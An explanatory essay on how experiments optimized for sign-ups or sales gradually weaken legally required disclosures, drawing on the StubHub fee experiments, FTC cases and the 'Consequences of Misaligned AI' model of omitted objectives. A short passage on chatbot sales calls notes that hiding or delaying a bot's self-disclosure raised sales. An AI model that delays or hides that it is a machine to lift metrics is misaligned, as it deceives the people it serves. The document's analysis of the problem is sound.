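# How optimization against engagement metrics erodes mandated transparency features

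## What is a mandated disclosure, and what is an engagement metric?

A mandated disclosure, or "notice" for short, is information or a choice that a law requires a company to show users, such as the full price of a subscription, the word "Sponsored" above an advertisement, or a button that refuses tracking. Many companies that show these notices also constantly test page designs and keep whichever scores best on clicks, sign-ups, time spent or a similar measure. If a clear notice lowers the score, the tests may come to favor designs that make the notice easier to miss.

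For example, an invented language-learning app has a checkout page with a heading that offers thirty days free. Under the heading, one sentence in bold black type states that after the trial the app costs $12.99 a month until the customer cancels in Settings. Below that are the fields for a card number and a green button labeled "Start free trial".

The law requires the bold sentence. In the United States, the *Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act* (2010) covers online sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats the customer's silence as a yes. Before taking billing information, the seller must disclose all material terms "clearly and conspicuously". The seller must also obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, lists the minimum disclosures in its notice *Rule Concerning the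 Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026): that the offer is a negative option, its total cost, any transfer of billing details to a third party, and how to cancel.

The page also belongs to a team whose managers judge it by how many visitors start a trial. Some visitors stop to think when they read the bold sentence, and a few of them leave. Someone on the team could wonder whether to make the sentence a little less prominent without wishing the customer any harm.

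California law is more specific than federal law about how prominent a notice must be. Prominence means how noticeable the notice is, given its size, position, timing, contrast and wording. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17601* requires the terms to be in larger type than the surrounding text, in a contrasting type, font or color, or set off by marks, in a way that clearly calls attention to them. The terms must also appear in "visual proximity" to the request for consent, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automatic renewal and continuous service offers* (2024) explains. Neither the federal nor the Californian text gives a minimum size in points, so companies can choose from a range of designs. The legal floor is the least prominent version of a notice that still satisfies the rule, or that the company believes satisfies it.

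Belief about the legal minimum matters because the minimum is hard to determine. The FTC judges each negative option individually, partly by what consumers understood from the advertisement as a whole. The minimum also changes. The FTC issued a broader rule in October 2024, but a federal appeals court vacated it in July 2025, before it took full effect, because the agency had omitted a preliminary analysis. The agency began the rulemaking again in March 2026. California, by contrast, has tightened its 2009 law several times. In explaining why the legislature returned to the subject in 2017, the California Senate Judiciary Committee mentions lawsuits suggesting that businesses were "pushing the envelope with what was lawful".

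### Notices, labels, choices and public records

The renewal sentence is a notice in the everyday sense, a statement of terms that a person should read before agreeing to them. Such notices usually list prices, fees and renewal dates, and regulators keep adding to what they must include. In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that could lead to federal charges against companies that secretly vary prices by what they think each customer will pay, according to ABC News' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026).

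Labels are shorter disclosures that tell people what a piece of content is, such as "Sponsored" on a search result or "AI-generated" on a picture. A platform that earns money from ad clicks has a financial interest in how visible the "Sponsored" label is.

Other mandated features give the user a choice. A cookie banner, the box where visitors can accept tracking, may also have to let them reject it. A feed may have to include a switch that turns off profiling, the use of a person's past behavior to select what that person sees. The metric these features affect is often the consent rate, the share of visitors shown a cookie banner who accept tracking. Many sites leave the banner to a consent management platform, a company whose software displays it and records visitors' answers.

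Some disclosures are public records, such as ad libraries, which are searchable archives of the advertisements a platform has carried. Their main users are journalists, researchers and regulators. Ordinary customers don't go through an ad library when making a purchase, so experiments that measure sign-ups or clicks will seldom affect it. If an ad library deteriorates, underfunding is a more likely cause than an experiment, so the argument about optimization should be applied more carefully to ad libraries than to checkout pages.

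### From random assignment to launch

Suppose someone on the app's team proposes setting the renewal sentence in smaller gray type. The team builds a page with that change and runs an A/B test, a randomized experiment that shows different versions of an interface, called variants, to different users and compares a metric. Software randomly assigns each visitor to the existing page (the control) or the new one (the treatment). With enough visitors, the two groups will contain nearly the same mix of phones, countries and incomes, so any difference in their behavior must come from the page or from chance.

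After two weeks, 100,000 people have seen each page. On the control page, 4,000 of them (4.0%) started a trial, compared with 4,200 (4.2%) on the treatment page. If the pages were equally good at producing trials, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in forty. A common convention treats a result as statistically significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, so the gray sentence wins. A manager approves the launch, and every visitor sees it from then on.

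Nobody in this procedure checked whether the additional 200 people knew that they would have to pay. The comparison did not include comprehension, which is the share of users who know what the notice was meant to tell them after seeing the interface. Complaints could not have revealed the problem either, because the test ended after fourteen days and the earliest charge comes after the thirty free days.

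A target metric is the number that an optimization process is meant to raise. Strictly, an engagement metric counts use of a product, such as clicks, visits or minutes, but sign-ups, consent rate and revenue can also be the target in a test. In *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) require a metric that analysts can compute, that responds within the duration of the experiment, and that is sensitive enough to register a small change. The number of trials started meets all three requirements and is already in the server logs, whereas the team would have to ask people questions to measure comprehension.

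Companies usually look at more than one metric. A guardrail metric is one that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit, whatever it does for the target metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which sets out the decision rules for experiments at the music service Spotify, pairs guardrails with "non-inferiority" tests, in which experimenters have to show that the guardrail has not dropped by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The paper shows that adding more of these tests does not require a stricter significance level. If a launch requires every guardrail to pass, adding another cannot make a bad change more likely to launch.

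Guardrails can change what a company ships. When engineers at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, added links to advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. The engineers made up for the space the links took by showing fewer advertisements per search. With that change, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, and users were no worse off by Bing's measures.

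However, a guardrail protects only what somebody chose to measure. Microsoft's experimentation team recommends a core set of metrics for every test in a product, covering user satisfaction, guardrails, features and engagement, and data quality. A team could include comprehension of a renewal notice among its guardrails, but the recommendation doesn't require it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert, summarizing a 2022 FTC staff report, advises companies to consider how a design affects people's understanding of the material terms, as well as sales or click-through rates, which suggests that companies don't routinely do so.

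According to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple feature that produces a very large gain turns up only once every few years. Most of the gains from such a program must therefore come from small changes, and changing the type size by a few points is a typical one.

Two other methods need less human attention. One is a bandit, an algorithm that shifts traffic toward better-scoring variants while the experiment is running. On the checkout page, it might start with an even split and by the second week show the gray sentence to nine in ten visitors, without a meeting to approve the launch.

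Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding outputs that score well, so that it produces more of them. Instead of choosing among pages that people designed, such a system could write the renewal sentence itself and be rewarded for each new trial.

In *Dark commercial patterns*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), McSpedden-Brown (2022) expects algorithms to gradually replace A/B tests run by people, and warns that these automated experiments may lack oversight. A manipulative design could then go live without a person having designed it.

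### Dark patterns and growth teams

Manipulative designs are usually called "dark patterns". Harry Brignull, a user experience designer, coined the term in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that make people do things they did not mean to do. The term now means an interface design that steers users into choices they would not make if informed and unobstructed.

Shops had long used such tricks, for example by advertising closing-down sales and then staying open. From the 1970s on, behavioral economists supplied a theory by documenting regular errors in human judgment, such as sticking with whatever option is preselected. Some of them later proposed that governments and employers use these errors to "nudge" people for their own good, and businesses adopted the method for other purposes.

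The third ingredient was the growth team, a group of programmers, designers and marketers whose job is to increase the number of users. In 1996, the founders of the email service Hotmail had an early success when they added a line to every outgoing message inviting the recipient to get a free account. Later efforts were more aggressive, and LinkedIn settled a class action over the repeated invitations it sent to its members' contacts between 2011 and 2014. As services ran out of new people to recruit, the same teams used the same techniques to draw more revenue from existing users.

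A/B testing suited this work because designers could not work out the details from theory alone. A designer may know that urgency sells but not whether a false countdown should start at five minutes or fifteen, and can find out by testing both. The practice spread to every part of the page. In 2009 Douglas Bowman, until then a leading visual designer at Google, complained that a team unable to decide between two blues was testing 41 shades between them.

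Designers do not necessarily set out to deceive. McSpedden-Brown cites research in which designers often wanted to act ethically but worked under commercial pressure, and notes that some may not realize their interfaces contain dark patterns. Lawmakers have begun to cover unintentional dark patterns too. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 describes dark patterns as practices that distort people's choices "either purposefully or in effect", and California's privacy law of 2020 includes designs with the "substantial effect" of impairing choice. A company could meet either definition by acting on a test result that nobody examined closely.

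Dark patterns and weakened notices overlap, but each can occur without the other. A false countdown timer is a dark pattern even if it hides no mandated disclosure, and a notice can weaken through neglect on a page that doesn't try to steer users.

### Minimizing, burying and reframing

A mandated disclosure can become less effective even when some of it stays on the site. Minimizing a disclosure means making it smaller, fainter or later to appear. In the language app's checkout, the renewal sentence keeps its full wording but changes from bold black to pale gray, shrinks by two sizes, and moves from above the card fields to beneath the button.

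Burying moves the notice behind a click or below the visible part of the page. For example, the checkout page may no longer show the price, which appears only in a window opened by a small link labeled "Offer details". Anyone looking for the price can find it in two seconds, but the law was written for visitors who don't know there is anything to find.

Reframing keeps a disclosure's type and position but changes the wording until it no longer informs the reader. The bold sentence now reads: "After day 30, your learning continues at our standard plan rate." Someone could read it and still not know the price, or that they have to act to avoid the charge.

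All three versions would be risky in California. The gray sentence no longer stands out from its surroundings, the link separates the terms from the request for consent, and the rewritten sentence omits the recurring charge, which the California Business and Professions Code requires sellers to show. An inspector can catch the first two problems by measuring type size and contrast in a screenshot and counting the clicks between the checkout and the price. The rewritten sentence passes these layout checks. To catch its omission, someone has to compare it with the list of required terms or ask a sample of users what they think they will pay.

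### Favoring weak notices and causing them

Critics who blame optimization for poor disclosure usually conflate two claims that require different evidence. One is that optimization favors weaker notices. If a clear notice lowers the target metric and no guardrail protects the notice, A/B tests, bandits and reinforcement learning will tend to select a variant that is fainter, vaguer or buried deeper in the interface. This claim is about a process, and researchers can test it with experiments that measure whether clear notices lower the metrics, by how much, and whether the selection procedure detects the difference.

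The other claim, a historical one, is that optimization has caused the weak notices found on actual checkout pages and cookie banners. A survey of bad notices cannot establish this, however large it is, because bad notices can have other causes. A lawyer may have drafted the notice to protect the company rather than to inform anyone. A small firm may have copied a competitor's page or installed a template, and an executive may have ordered the price moved without any test. Optimization could also strongly favor weak notices and still have caused few of them, if legal departments keep the mandated text out of experiments.

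An investigator trying to trace a particular weak notice to optimization would want the company's own records of which variants it tested, how the clearer one affected its metrics, and who decided what to launch. Companies rarely publish these records, but some have come out through litigation, as in the FTC's suit over enrollment in Amazon Prime.

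## Do clear disclosures lower the metrics companies optimize?

Optimizing for a metric favors weak notices only if clear notices lower that metric. Experiments on real customers can test whether they do, and one of the largest was about fees on event tickets.

### The StubHub experiment

StubHub is an American website where people resell tickets to concerts and games. In 2015, buyers paid the seller's list price plus a fee of about 15% and any shipping. The site had included these fees in every price it showed since January 2014. In August 2015, it ran an experiment on several million U.S. visitors over about ten days. Half of them, chosen at random, saw only list prices until checkout, when the fee appeared. The other half still saw full prices, along with a conspicuous announcement that these included all charges.

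Both groups saw the total before they paid, so the only difference was when they saw it. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) found that visitors in the late-fee group spent 20.6% more than those in the upfront-fee group and were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once. Relative to the late-fee group, showing the fee early reduced StubHub's buyers by about 12% and its revenue by about 17%. By comparison, the gray sentence in the hypothetical language app won its test with a gain of 5%.

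*Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, noted that a last-minute fee might disgust shoppers enough to reduce sales. Visitors in the late-fee group were 19% more likely to click on a ticket, but 45% less likely to buy once they reached the final page. Enough additional shoppers reached that page to more than offset the additional departures.

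Spending rose by a larger percentage than the number of buyers because people also chose better seats. A percentage fee is larger on an expensive ticket, so leaving it out of the listed price makes an upgrade look cheaper than it is. Someone willing to pay $100 in total might pick a ticket listed at $100 and end up paying $115. Revenue is the number of buyers multiplied by average spending per buyer, so small percentage changes in the two roughly add up. Here, 14.1% more buyers and 5.4% more spending per buyer add up to 19.5%, and about 28% of that sum comes from the increase per buyer.

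Blake and colleagues treat 28% as a minimum. Showing the fee late also drew in people who cared less about the event and bought cheaper tickets, which lowered the average price. People who would have bought anyway must therefore have upgraded by more than 5.4%. Seat locations are consistent with this, since buyers who saw the fee late were relatively more likely to sit in rows A to D.

The experiment had flaws, but none that would account for an effect this large. For the first half hour, the software put every logged-in user in the late-fee group. It also put too many users with one combination of browser and operating system in that group. The researchers excluded both sets of users, which left about two-thirds of the sample, and report that the main results hold when those users are included.

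StubHub had also run a test in 2012, when it normally showed fees only late in the purchase. It showed full prices upfront for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer games, and visitors were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those games. The result is weak evidence by itself because, with so few games, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in thirteen. Some fans may also have switched to games that only looked cheaper because their fees appeared later. Still, the result agrees with the larger experiment, which StubHub ran when showing full prices upfront was its normal practice.

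On September 1, 2015, StubHub switched its whole site to showing fees late in the purchase. No federal rule then required ticket sellers to include fees in the first price they showed, although airlines had been under such a rule since 2012. StubHub had therefore withdrawn a voluntary disclosure. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) attributes the change to competition from rival sites, which were not showing their full prices and so made StubHub's tickets look more expensive.

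### Three days in May 2025

Ten years later, upfront pricing became mandatory for live-event tickets and short-term lodging when the FTC's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees (the Fees Rule) took effect on May 12, 2025. Wherever a business shows a price, it must show the total, including all mandatory fees, more prominently than other pricing information. The total may exclude taxes, shipping and optional extras. StubHub had filed two comments supporting the rule, which it said would "eliminate consumer confusion".

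The National Football League (NFL) was due to release its schedule on May 14, two days after the rule took effect. According to the FTC's complaint, StubHub called the release "a 99th percentile traffic event for us" in an internal plan. It planned to comply in phases over two days, starting after the deadline and ending with NFL tickets. On May 14, StubHub listed a seat for the Philadelphia Eagles at the Dallas Cowboys at $236 and showed the $59 fee only on the checkout screen, where it itemized the charges without adding them up. The FTC sent StubHub a warning letter that day.

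In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), the FTC chairman writes that StubHub fixed the problem by the next day and that executives had judged the competitive advantage to be worth the risk of getting caught. The complaint describes a rollout plan and a traffic forecast, but does not allege that executives made this judgment. Engineers often avoid changing a website just before a rush in case they break it, so the planners may have been worried about an outage, lost sales, or both.

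In a June 2025 document looking back at the rollout, StubHub reported that its sales had at first trended upward because competitors had switched to full prices and it had not. It predicted that it would "generally lose sales/share" after switching, because "Lowest lead-in price wins."

The FTC filed its complaint and a settlement on April 9, 2026. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), StubHub neither admits nor denies the allegations. It must put $10 million into a fund that refunds fees to people who bought tickets to U.S. events from May 12 through May 14, 2025.

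The June document describes a cost that the 2015 experiment did not isolate. Shoppers comparing two websites tend to choose the lower initial price, so a seller that is the only one to show its fees upfront loses customers to sellers that hide theirs. A rule that binds every seller removes that disadvantage, but sellers still lose some sales because some people buy less when they know the full price.

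The size of that remaining cost in 2025 is hard to determine from public figures. StubHub's *FY2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists the change to full prices among the one-time events that disrupted growth in the North American resale market, but does not estimate its effect. Total sales on the site still rose 6% that year, to $9.2 billion. Comparing 2025 with 2024 is a poor measure of the rule, however, because the 2024 sales included Taylor Swift's record-breaking Eras Tour.

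### Other tests of upfront prices

Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, got results similar to StubHub's, if the FTC's account is right. The FTC and seven states accused Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, of deceptive pricing in their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, And Other Relief* (2025). The complaint describes a 2015 test in which Ticketmaster moved the fees behind a link labeled "Price Details" and sold more tickets.

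In 2023 Ticketmaster tested a switch that let shoppers see prices with fees included. Moving the switch from a filter menu to a place above the seat list raised its use by 256.5% on the website and 178.2% in the app. Ticketmaster concluded that the greater prominence had an "adverse impact on purchase behavior," estimated the loss at nearly $50 million a year, and left the switch in the menu.

According to the complaint, Ticketmaster found that shoppers who used the switch were less likely to continue to checkout, but people who look for the full price may be short of money to begin with. The better comparison is between everyone who saw the prominent switch and everyone who saw the buried one, whether or not they used it. The complaint quotes the company's conclusion about prominence but doesn't give the size of the difference between these two groups.

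Live Nation (2024) also reported the opposite effect in a press release, saying that showing total prices had raised completed sales by 8% in six months, with fewer abandoned carts at checkout. The company had introduced the policy across all its U.S. venues and festivals, so the tours on sale at the time may explain some or all of the increase.

The fall in abandoned carts is weak evidence of higher sales. At StubHub, 33% of upfront-fee visitors who reached the last page bought a ticket, compared with 19% of late-fee visitors, but the upfront-fee group bought fewer tickets overall. When fees are shown upfront, people who dislike the price leave before putting anything in a cart.

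A more credible null result comes from a large German cinema. In an online field experiment with more than 34,000 customers, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2019) hid the surcharge for 3D films from some customers until checkout. Those customers were more likely to start buying a ticket but also more likely to give up at the end, and the two effects canceled out. They argue that online shoppers often have a single product in mind and can back out with a click.

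Backing out was just as easy at StubHub, where hidden fees still raised sales, so ease of leaving cannot be the whole explanation. The range of choice may matter more. Someone who has picked a film has little left to compare, whereas a StubHub visitor looks through dozens of seats at different prices, and a fee revealed late distorts every comparison. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) found an effect in the same direction as StubHub's in supermarkets, where shoppers also compare many products. Blake and colleagues interpret that study as showing that leaving a 7.35% sales tax off the shelf price raises revenue by about 8%.

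### Chatbots, AI labels and sponsored posts

Besides prices, companies may have to disclose that people are dealing with a machine, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires. The best-known field experiment on this kind of disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates both that law and today's conversational systems. The researchers worked with a financial services company and randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a human or a chatbot.

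When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as well as proficient human workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Announcing at the start of the call that it was a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the conversation or when the customer had used AI before. A company that optimized such calls for sales would have a reason to delay the announcement, just as StubHub gained from showing its fee later.

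The 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for today. Customers in 2019 had little experience with conversational software, and many people now talk to it every day. If familiarity reduces the penalty, as the 2019 results suggest, the penalty may now be much smaller. It could also be larger in settings where people now expect a human and resent finding a machine.

Telling customers that they are dealing with a chatbot can make them less or more willing to stay with a company, depending on the situation. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022) asked participants to imagine dealing with a customer service chatbot. For important requests, disclosure lowered trust, which reduced participants' intention to stay with the company. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made them more willing to stay, apparently because they expected less of a machine.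 The study measured stated intentions in imagined situations, which are weaker evidence than purchases.

Labels on AI-generated content have a smaller effect than the chatbot's announcement had. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with the label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. It may differ in size for advertisements, which are meant to get clicks or purchases rather than belief.

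Research on sponsored posts, such as an influencer's paid recommendation, has measured attitudes more often than sales. Across the dozens of experiments pooled in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal et al., 2020), disclosure helped people recognize advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the person recommending it. An advertiser would expect some loss of sales, but the pooled results do not include a figure comparable to StubHub's 12%.

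### Gains that arrive after the test

Companies sometimes argue that honesty is good for business in the long run, because customers who know what they are buying complain less and buy again more often. This could be true even of a notice that lowered the company's metrics in every short-term test.

Suppose the 200 additional people who started a trial on the language app's gray page all forget to cancel and pay $12.99, which brings in $2,598. Half of them notice the charge and demand a refund, so the company returns $1,299. If each refund also costs $15 in staff time and card fees, the company loses another $1,500. It has then lost $201 on the page that won the two-week test, which recorded only the additional trials.

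Running the test longer would only partly help. Suppose the bold sentence raises the share of trial customers who are still subscribed a year later from 40% to 42%. With about 4,000 trial customers on each page, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fourteen. That misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the company would record a real and worthwhile improvement as no effect. Measurement also becomes less reliable over time, because people delete the cookies (small files in the browser) that websites use to recognize them, or return on another device.

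Damage to a company's reputation is even harder to measure with an A/B test. If a company becomes known for hidden charges, people who saw the clear page hear about it too. Both groups then become less likely to return, so the difference between them stays near zero even if the damage is large. Researchers would have to compare whole cities or countries, or follow the company before and after a change, to detect the damage.

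The StubHub data contain little evidence that showing fees late drives customers away. Among people who bought during the experiment, those shown fees late were 3.3% less likely to have abandoned the site over the following year. Blake and colleagues warn that the purchase itself may have made some of them more likely to return, by teaching them that StubHub was reliable. The researchers could also follow people who had logged in before the experiment, whether or not they bought. Among these people, the difference in return rates between the fee groups was 0.65% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

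Experience did little to protect shoppers either. When the fee came late, visitors with at least ten earlier visits on record spent 15% more, and new visitors spent about 22% more. In the three months after StubHub extended late fees to everyone, buyers who had already seen them during the experiment spent as much per purchase as buyers seeing them for the first time.

This is evidence only against a quick loss of trust. The two groups saw different price displays for only ten days, after which everyone saw fees late in the purchase. The study therefore could not measure how a year of upfront prices would affect customer loyalty.

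### Informing people and putting them off

A notice may lower a metric by informing people, some of whom then decline an offer they would have regretted. It may also deter them without telling them anything useful, through an extra step or a warning more alarming than the fact behind it. A lower metric therefore does not prove that the notice informed anyone. Since lawmakers want customers to be informed, a company can fairly object to a notice that merely frightens them, and could redesign it without harming anyone.

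At StubHub, information is the better explanation. The upfront version added no extra click or fee warning and simply showed the full price. The late-fee version took more work to use. Visitors in that group were 56% more likely to open several listings, probably because they had to go back to checkout to learn each ticket's real price. Fewer than a quarter returned to the listings after seeing the fee, and those who did looked at cheaper seats. People who saw the full price from the start had already shifted to cheaper seats.

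The chatbot experiment is more ambiguous. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though the software and the offer were the same as in the undisclosed calls. That looks like prejudice against the caller rather than a judgment of the product. But some people may not want to discuss their finances with a machine, and they need to know that they are talking to one.

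Altay and Gilardi found a clearer case of a misleading notice. The AI label lowered ratings even when a human had written the headline. In their second experiment, they traced this aversion to readers' assumption that AI had written the piece without human supervision. When editors had checked the text, the label gave readers a false belief. More precise wording might inform readers better and remove much of the ratings penalty.

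Other notices work by making refusal easier, as a reject button on a cookie banner does, and need not teach visitors anything.

A company could separate the effect of the price from the effect of the bold type by testing a third page. One page would show the renewal price clearly in large, bold type, another would show it faintly, and the third would use the same large, bold type for harmless information, such as the date the trial ends. If the third page lost as many sign-ups as the clear one, the type would have caused the loss rather than the price. The company could also ask a sample from each group what they expected to pay, to see whether the clear page improved comprehension.

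### If nobody reads the notices

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the most thorough critics of mandated disclosure, would doubt that such measurements are worth the trouble. They argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure rarely works. Lawmakers use it to help people with unfamiliar and complicated decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or consenting to surgery. But most people lack the time or background knowledge to use the information, and many would rather not decide at all.

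Critics of mandated disclosure argue that each document is too long and competes with all the others that arrive in the same week. They say shortening the documents does not solve the problem, because the subject is still complicated. Legislators keep adding disclosures because they cost the state almost nothing and offend few people. When one fails, legislators usually require more. A disclosure can also take the place of a rule that would have protected people directly.

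There is good evidence that people ignore long legal texts. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visits to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the license agreement. The erosion argument assumes that clear disclosures lower the metrics companies optimize, and this assumption fails for such a document. If nobody reads the license, making it clearer or more obscure will not change sales, and an A/B test will give the company no reason to prefer either version.

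The StubHub fee does not fit this account of failure. When the full price was visible early, about 12% of buyers left without buying and others chose cheaper seats, so people were clearly using the information. The notice was a single dollar figure, placed where people were already comparing prices. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could fairly reply that a price is the easiest thing to disclose, and that its success is not evidence that disclosure works for privacy policies or loan documents. But renewal charges and cancellation terms are much closer to a ticket fee than to a license agreement.

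Their criticism therefore applies mostly to notices that nobody reads, and weakening those does not improve a company's metrics. The erosion argument applies mostly to notices that change what people buy. A company gains most by weakening these, and the ticket experiments suggest that the gain can exceed a tenth of sales.

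## Why does repeated A/B testing wear down a notice nobody set out to hide?

StubHub moved its fees to checkout in one large change, and the effect on sales was easy to see. A notice can also become less noticeable through a series of small changes, without anyone involved thinking they are hiding it. This requires only that the metric falls when the notice is clearer and that the team routinely keeps whichever page scores best.

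Let *d* be the prominence of a notice and *m*(*d*) the target metric, and suppose that *m* falls whenever *d* rises. In each round, the team tests the current page against a variant with prominence *d′* and keeps the variant only if *m*(*d′*) is greater than *m*(*d*), which happens only when *d′* is smaller than *d*. Each round therefore either lowers the notice's prominence or leaves it unchanged.

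This derivation does not depend on what the designers intend. Suppose they want a tidier page and try ten variants, five with a bolder notice and five with a fainter one. The bolder variants lose and the fainter ones launch, so the notice fades five times even though the designers had no preference. They may not be thinking about the notice at all. A larger photograph or a second button can push the price further down the screen, and the designers then attribute the test result to the photograph or button.

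This lack of intent matters in court. In *Deception by Design*, the law professor Lauren Willis explains that most American laws against deceptive business practices do not require proof of intent, but lawyers often rely on testimony or company records showing an intent to mislead. A team that never discussed hiding the price will have no such records. Willis concludes that when deception is profitable, algorithms that optimize only for profit will "inevitably" deceive. The derivation supports a weaker claim, because the drift also depends on which variants the team tries, whether its tests can detect the gain, and whether anything outside the metric stops it.

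### Five redesigns of one page

A hypothetical photo-storage service offers a free trial that renews at $9.99 a month. Its sign-up page states the price in bold black type above the button. Of its visitors, 10.0% start a trial, and 70% could state the renewal price if asked. The team then launches five redesigns. Each raises sign-ups by 2% in relative terms and lowers the share who could state the price by ten percentage points. The team doesn't notice the drop because it doesn't measure comprehension.

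| Round | Change to the price notice | Sign-up rate | Comprehension (unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bold black type above the button | 10.0% | 70% |
| 1 | Bold type becomes regular | 10.2% | 60% |
| 2 | Black becomes dark gray | 10.4% | 50% |
| 3 | Type shrinks from 16 to 13 pixels | 10.6% | 40% |
| 4 | Notice moves below the button | 10.8% | 30% |
| 5 | Dark gray becomes light gray | 11.0% | 20% |

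Five gains of 2% compound to about 10.4% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.104), so the last page brings in 10.4% more trials than the original. Anyone who saw the two pages side by side would notice that the price had become less visible. But the team never makes that comparison, because each winner becomes the baseline for the next test. In round two, for example, the team decides only whether to make one line of text slightly lighter.

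The moving baseline also makes the change hard to undo. If a new manager restores the original page, sign-ups fall from 11.0% to 10.0%. The company now treats 11.0% as normal, so the manager has to justify losing 9.4% of new customers. Amazon met the same problem when it tested clearer terms for Prime.

Even a comprehension guardrail could miss the decline. If the team rejected any redesign that lowered comprehension by more than 12 points from the current page, all five redesigns would pass, and comprehension would still fall by 50 points in total. If the team measured the drop from the original page instead, the second redesign would fail.

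### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the same pattern in a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that counts only some of them. The attributes draw on a limited resource, so once it is fully in use, more of one means less of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value there.

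Suppose that in the final state an omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that counts. That would increase the score, so the state could not have been final.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each. If the other two can fall no lower than zero, the total is about 14. In the paper's simulation, total value rises at first and then drops, so early results would give the designers no warning.

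A sign-up page meets some of the theorem's conditions better than others. Comprehension is often missing from the objective, as it was for the photo service. Space on a phone screen is limited, so showing the price in larger type leaves less room for everything else. The more important trade-off is that some people who understand the price decline the offer, so beyond a certain point the page cannot increase both comprehension and sign-ups. The trade-off condition fails for a license agreement that nobody opens, and for any notice that makes people more willing to buy.

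The theorem also assumes that optimization continues until no improvement is left. A real team tests only the variants its designers propose, and may move on to another page after a few rounds. The result describes where the process would end but not how long it would take, so a notice could remain well above its minimum for years.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it is not necessarily bad for omitted attributes to be at their minimum. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If a notice at its minimum still shows people the price, the second condition fails and the damage stays limited.

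Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," describes a related problem more loosely. At first, sign-ups are a reasonable measure of how many people want photo storage, and a faster page or a more generous free plan will raise both numbers. Once the team has made those improvements, the easiest sign-ups left to gain may come from people who have not understood the price.

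Optimizing a metric does not always harm the real goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies cases by what happens to the goal as the metric keeps rising. In some cases the goal keeps improving, and in the "strong" case it gets worse. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on where the extreme scores come from. Optimization remains useful if they come mostly from progress toward the goal, but it can become harmful if they come mostly from the gap between the metric and the goal. The second situation is more likely for a company with a poor product and a confusing price.

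### The law as a lower limit

Under a disclosure law, the company looks for the prominence *d* that gives the highest *m*(*d*) while keeping *d* at or above *L*, the legal minimum. If the metric falls whenever prominence rises, the solution is *d* = *L*. Companies with different products and designers will then end up with similarly faint notices, because the same legal minimum applies to all of them. Optimization makes that minimum the usual design, though lawmakers may have expected most firms to exceed it.

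Companies are unsure how visible the law requires a notice to be and whether anyone will enforce the requirement. Suppose a fainter notice would earn a company an extra $200,000 a year but raise the yearly chance of a $5 million penalty by one percentage point. The expected penalty would rise by only $50,000 a year, so a company that cares only about money would make the change. If the chance rose by five points, the expected penalty would rise by $250,000 and the company would keep the existing notice. Weak enforcement can therefore let a notice fade below the legal minimum, although a cautious legal department can stop the changes before then.

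Prominence also has several parts, and a rule may cover only some of them. If the law sets a minimum type size, the company can still reduce contrast or move the text. If the law requires only that the notice be present, the company can change all of these. It can then put the price behind a link or in a sentence that few people understand, and an inspector with a checklist will still find it. *Performance-Based Consumer Law* argues that companies with modern experimental methods can "run circles around" rules about disclosure and design.

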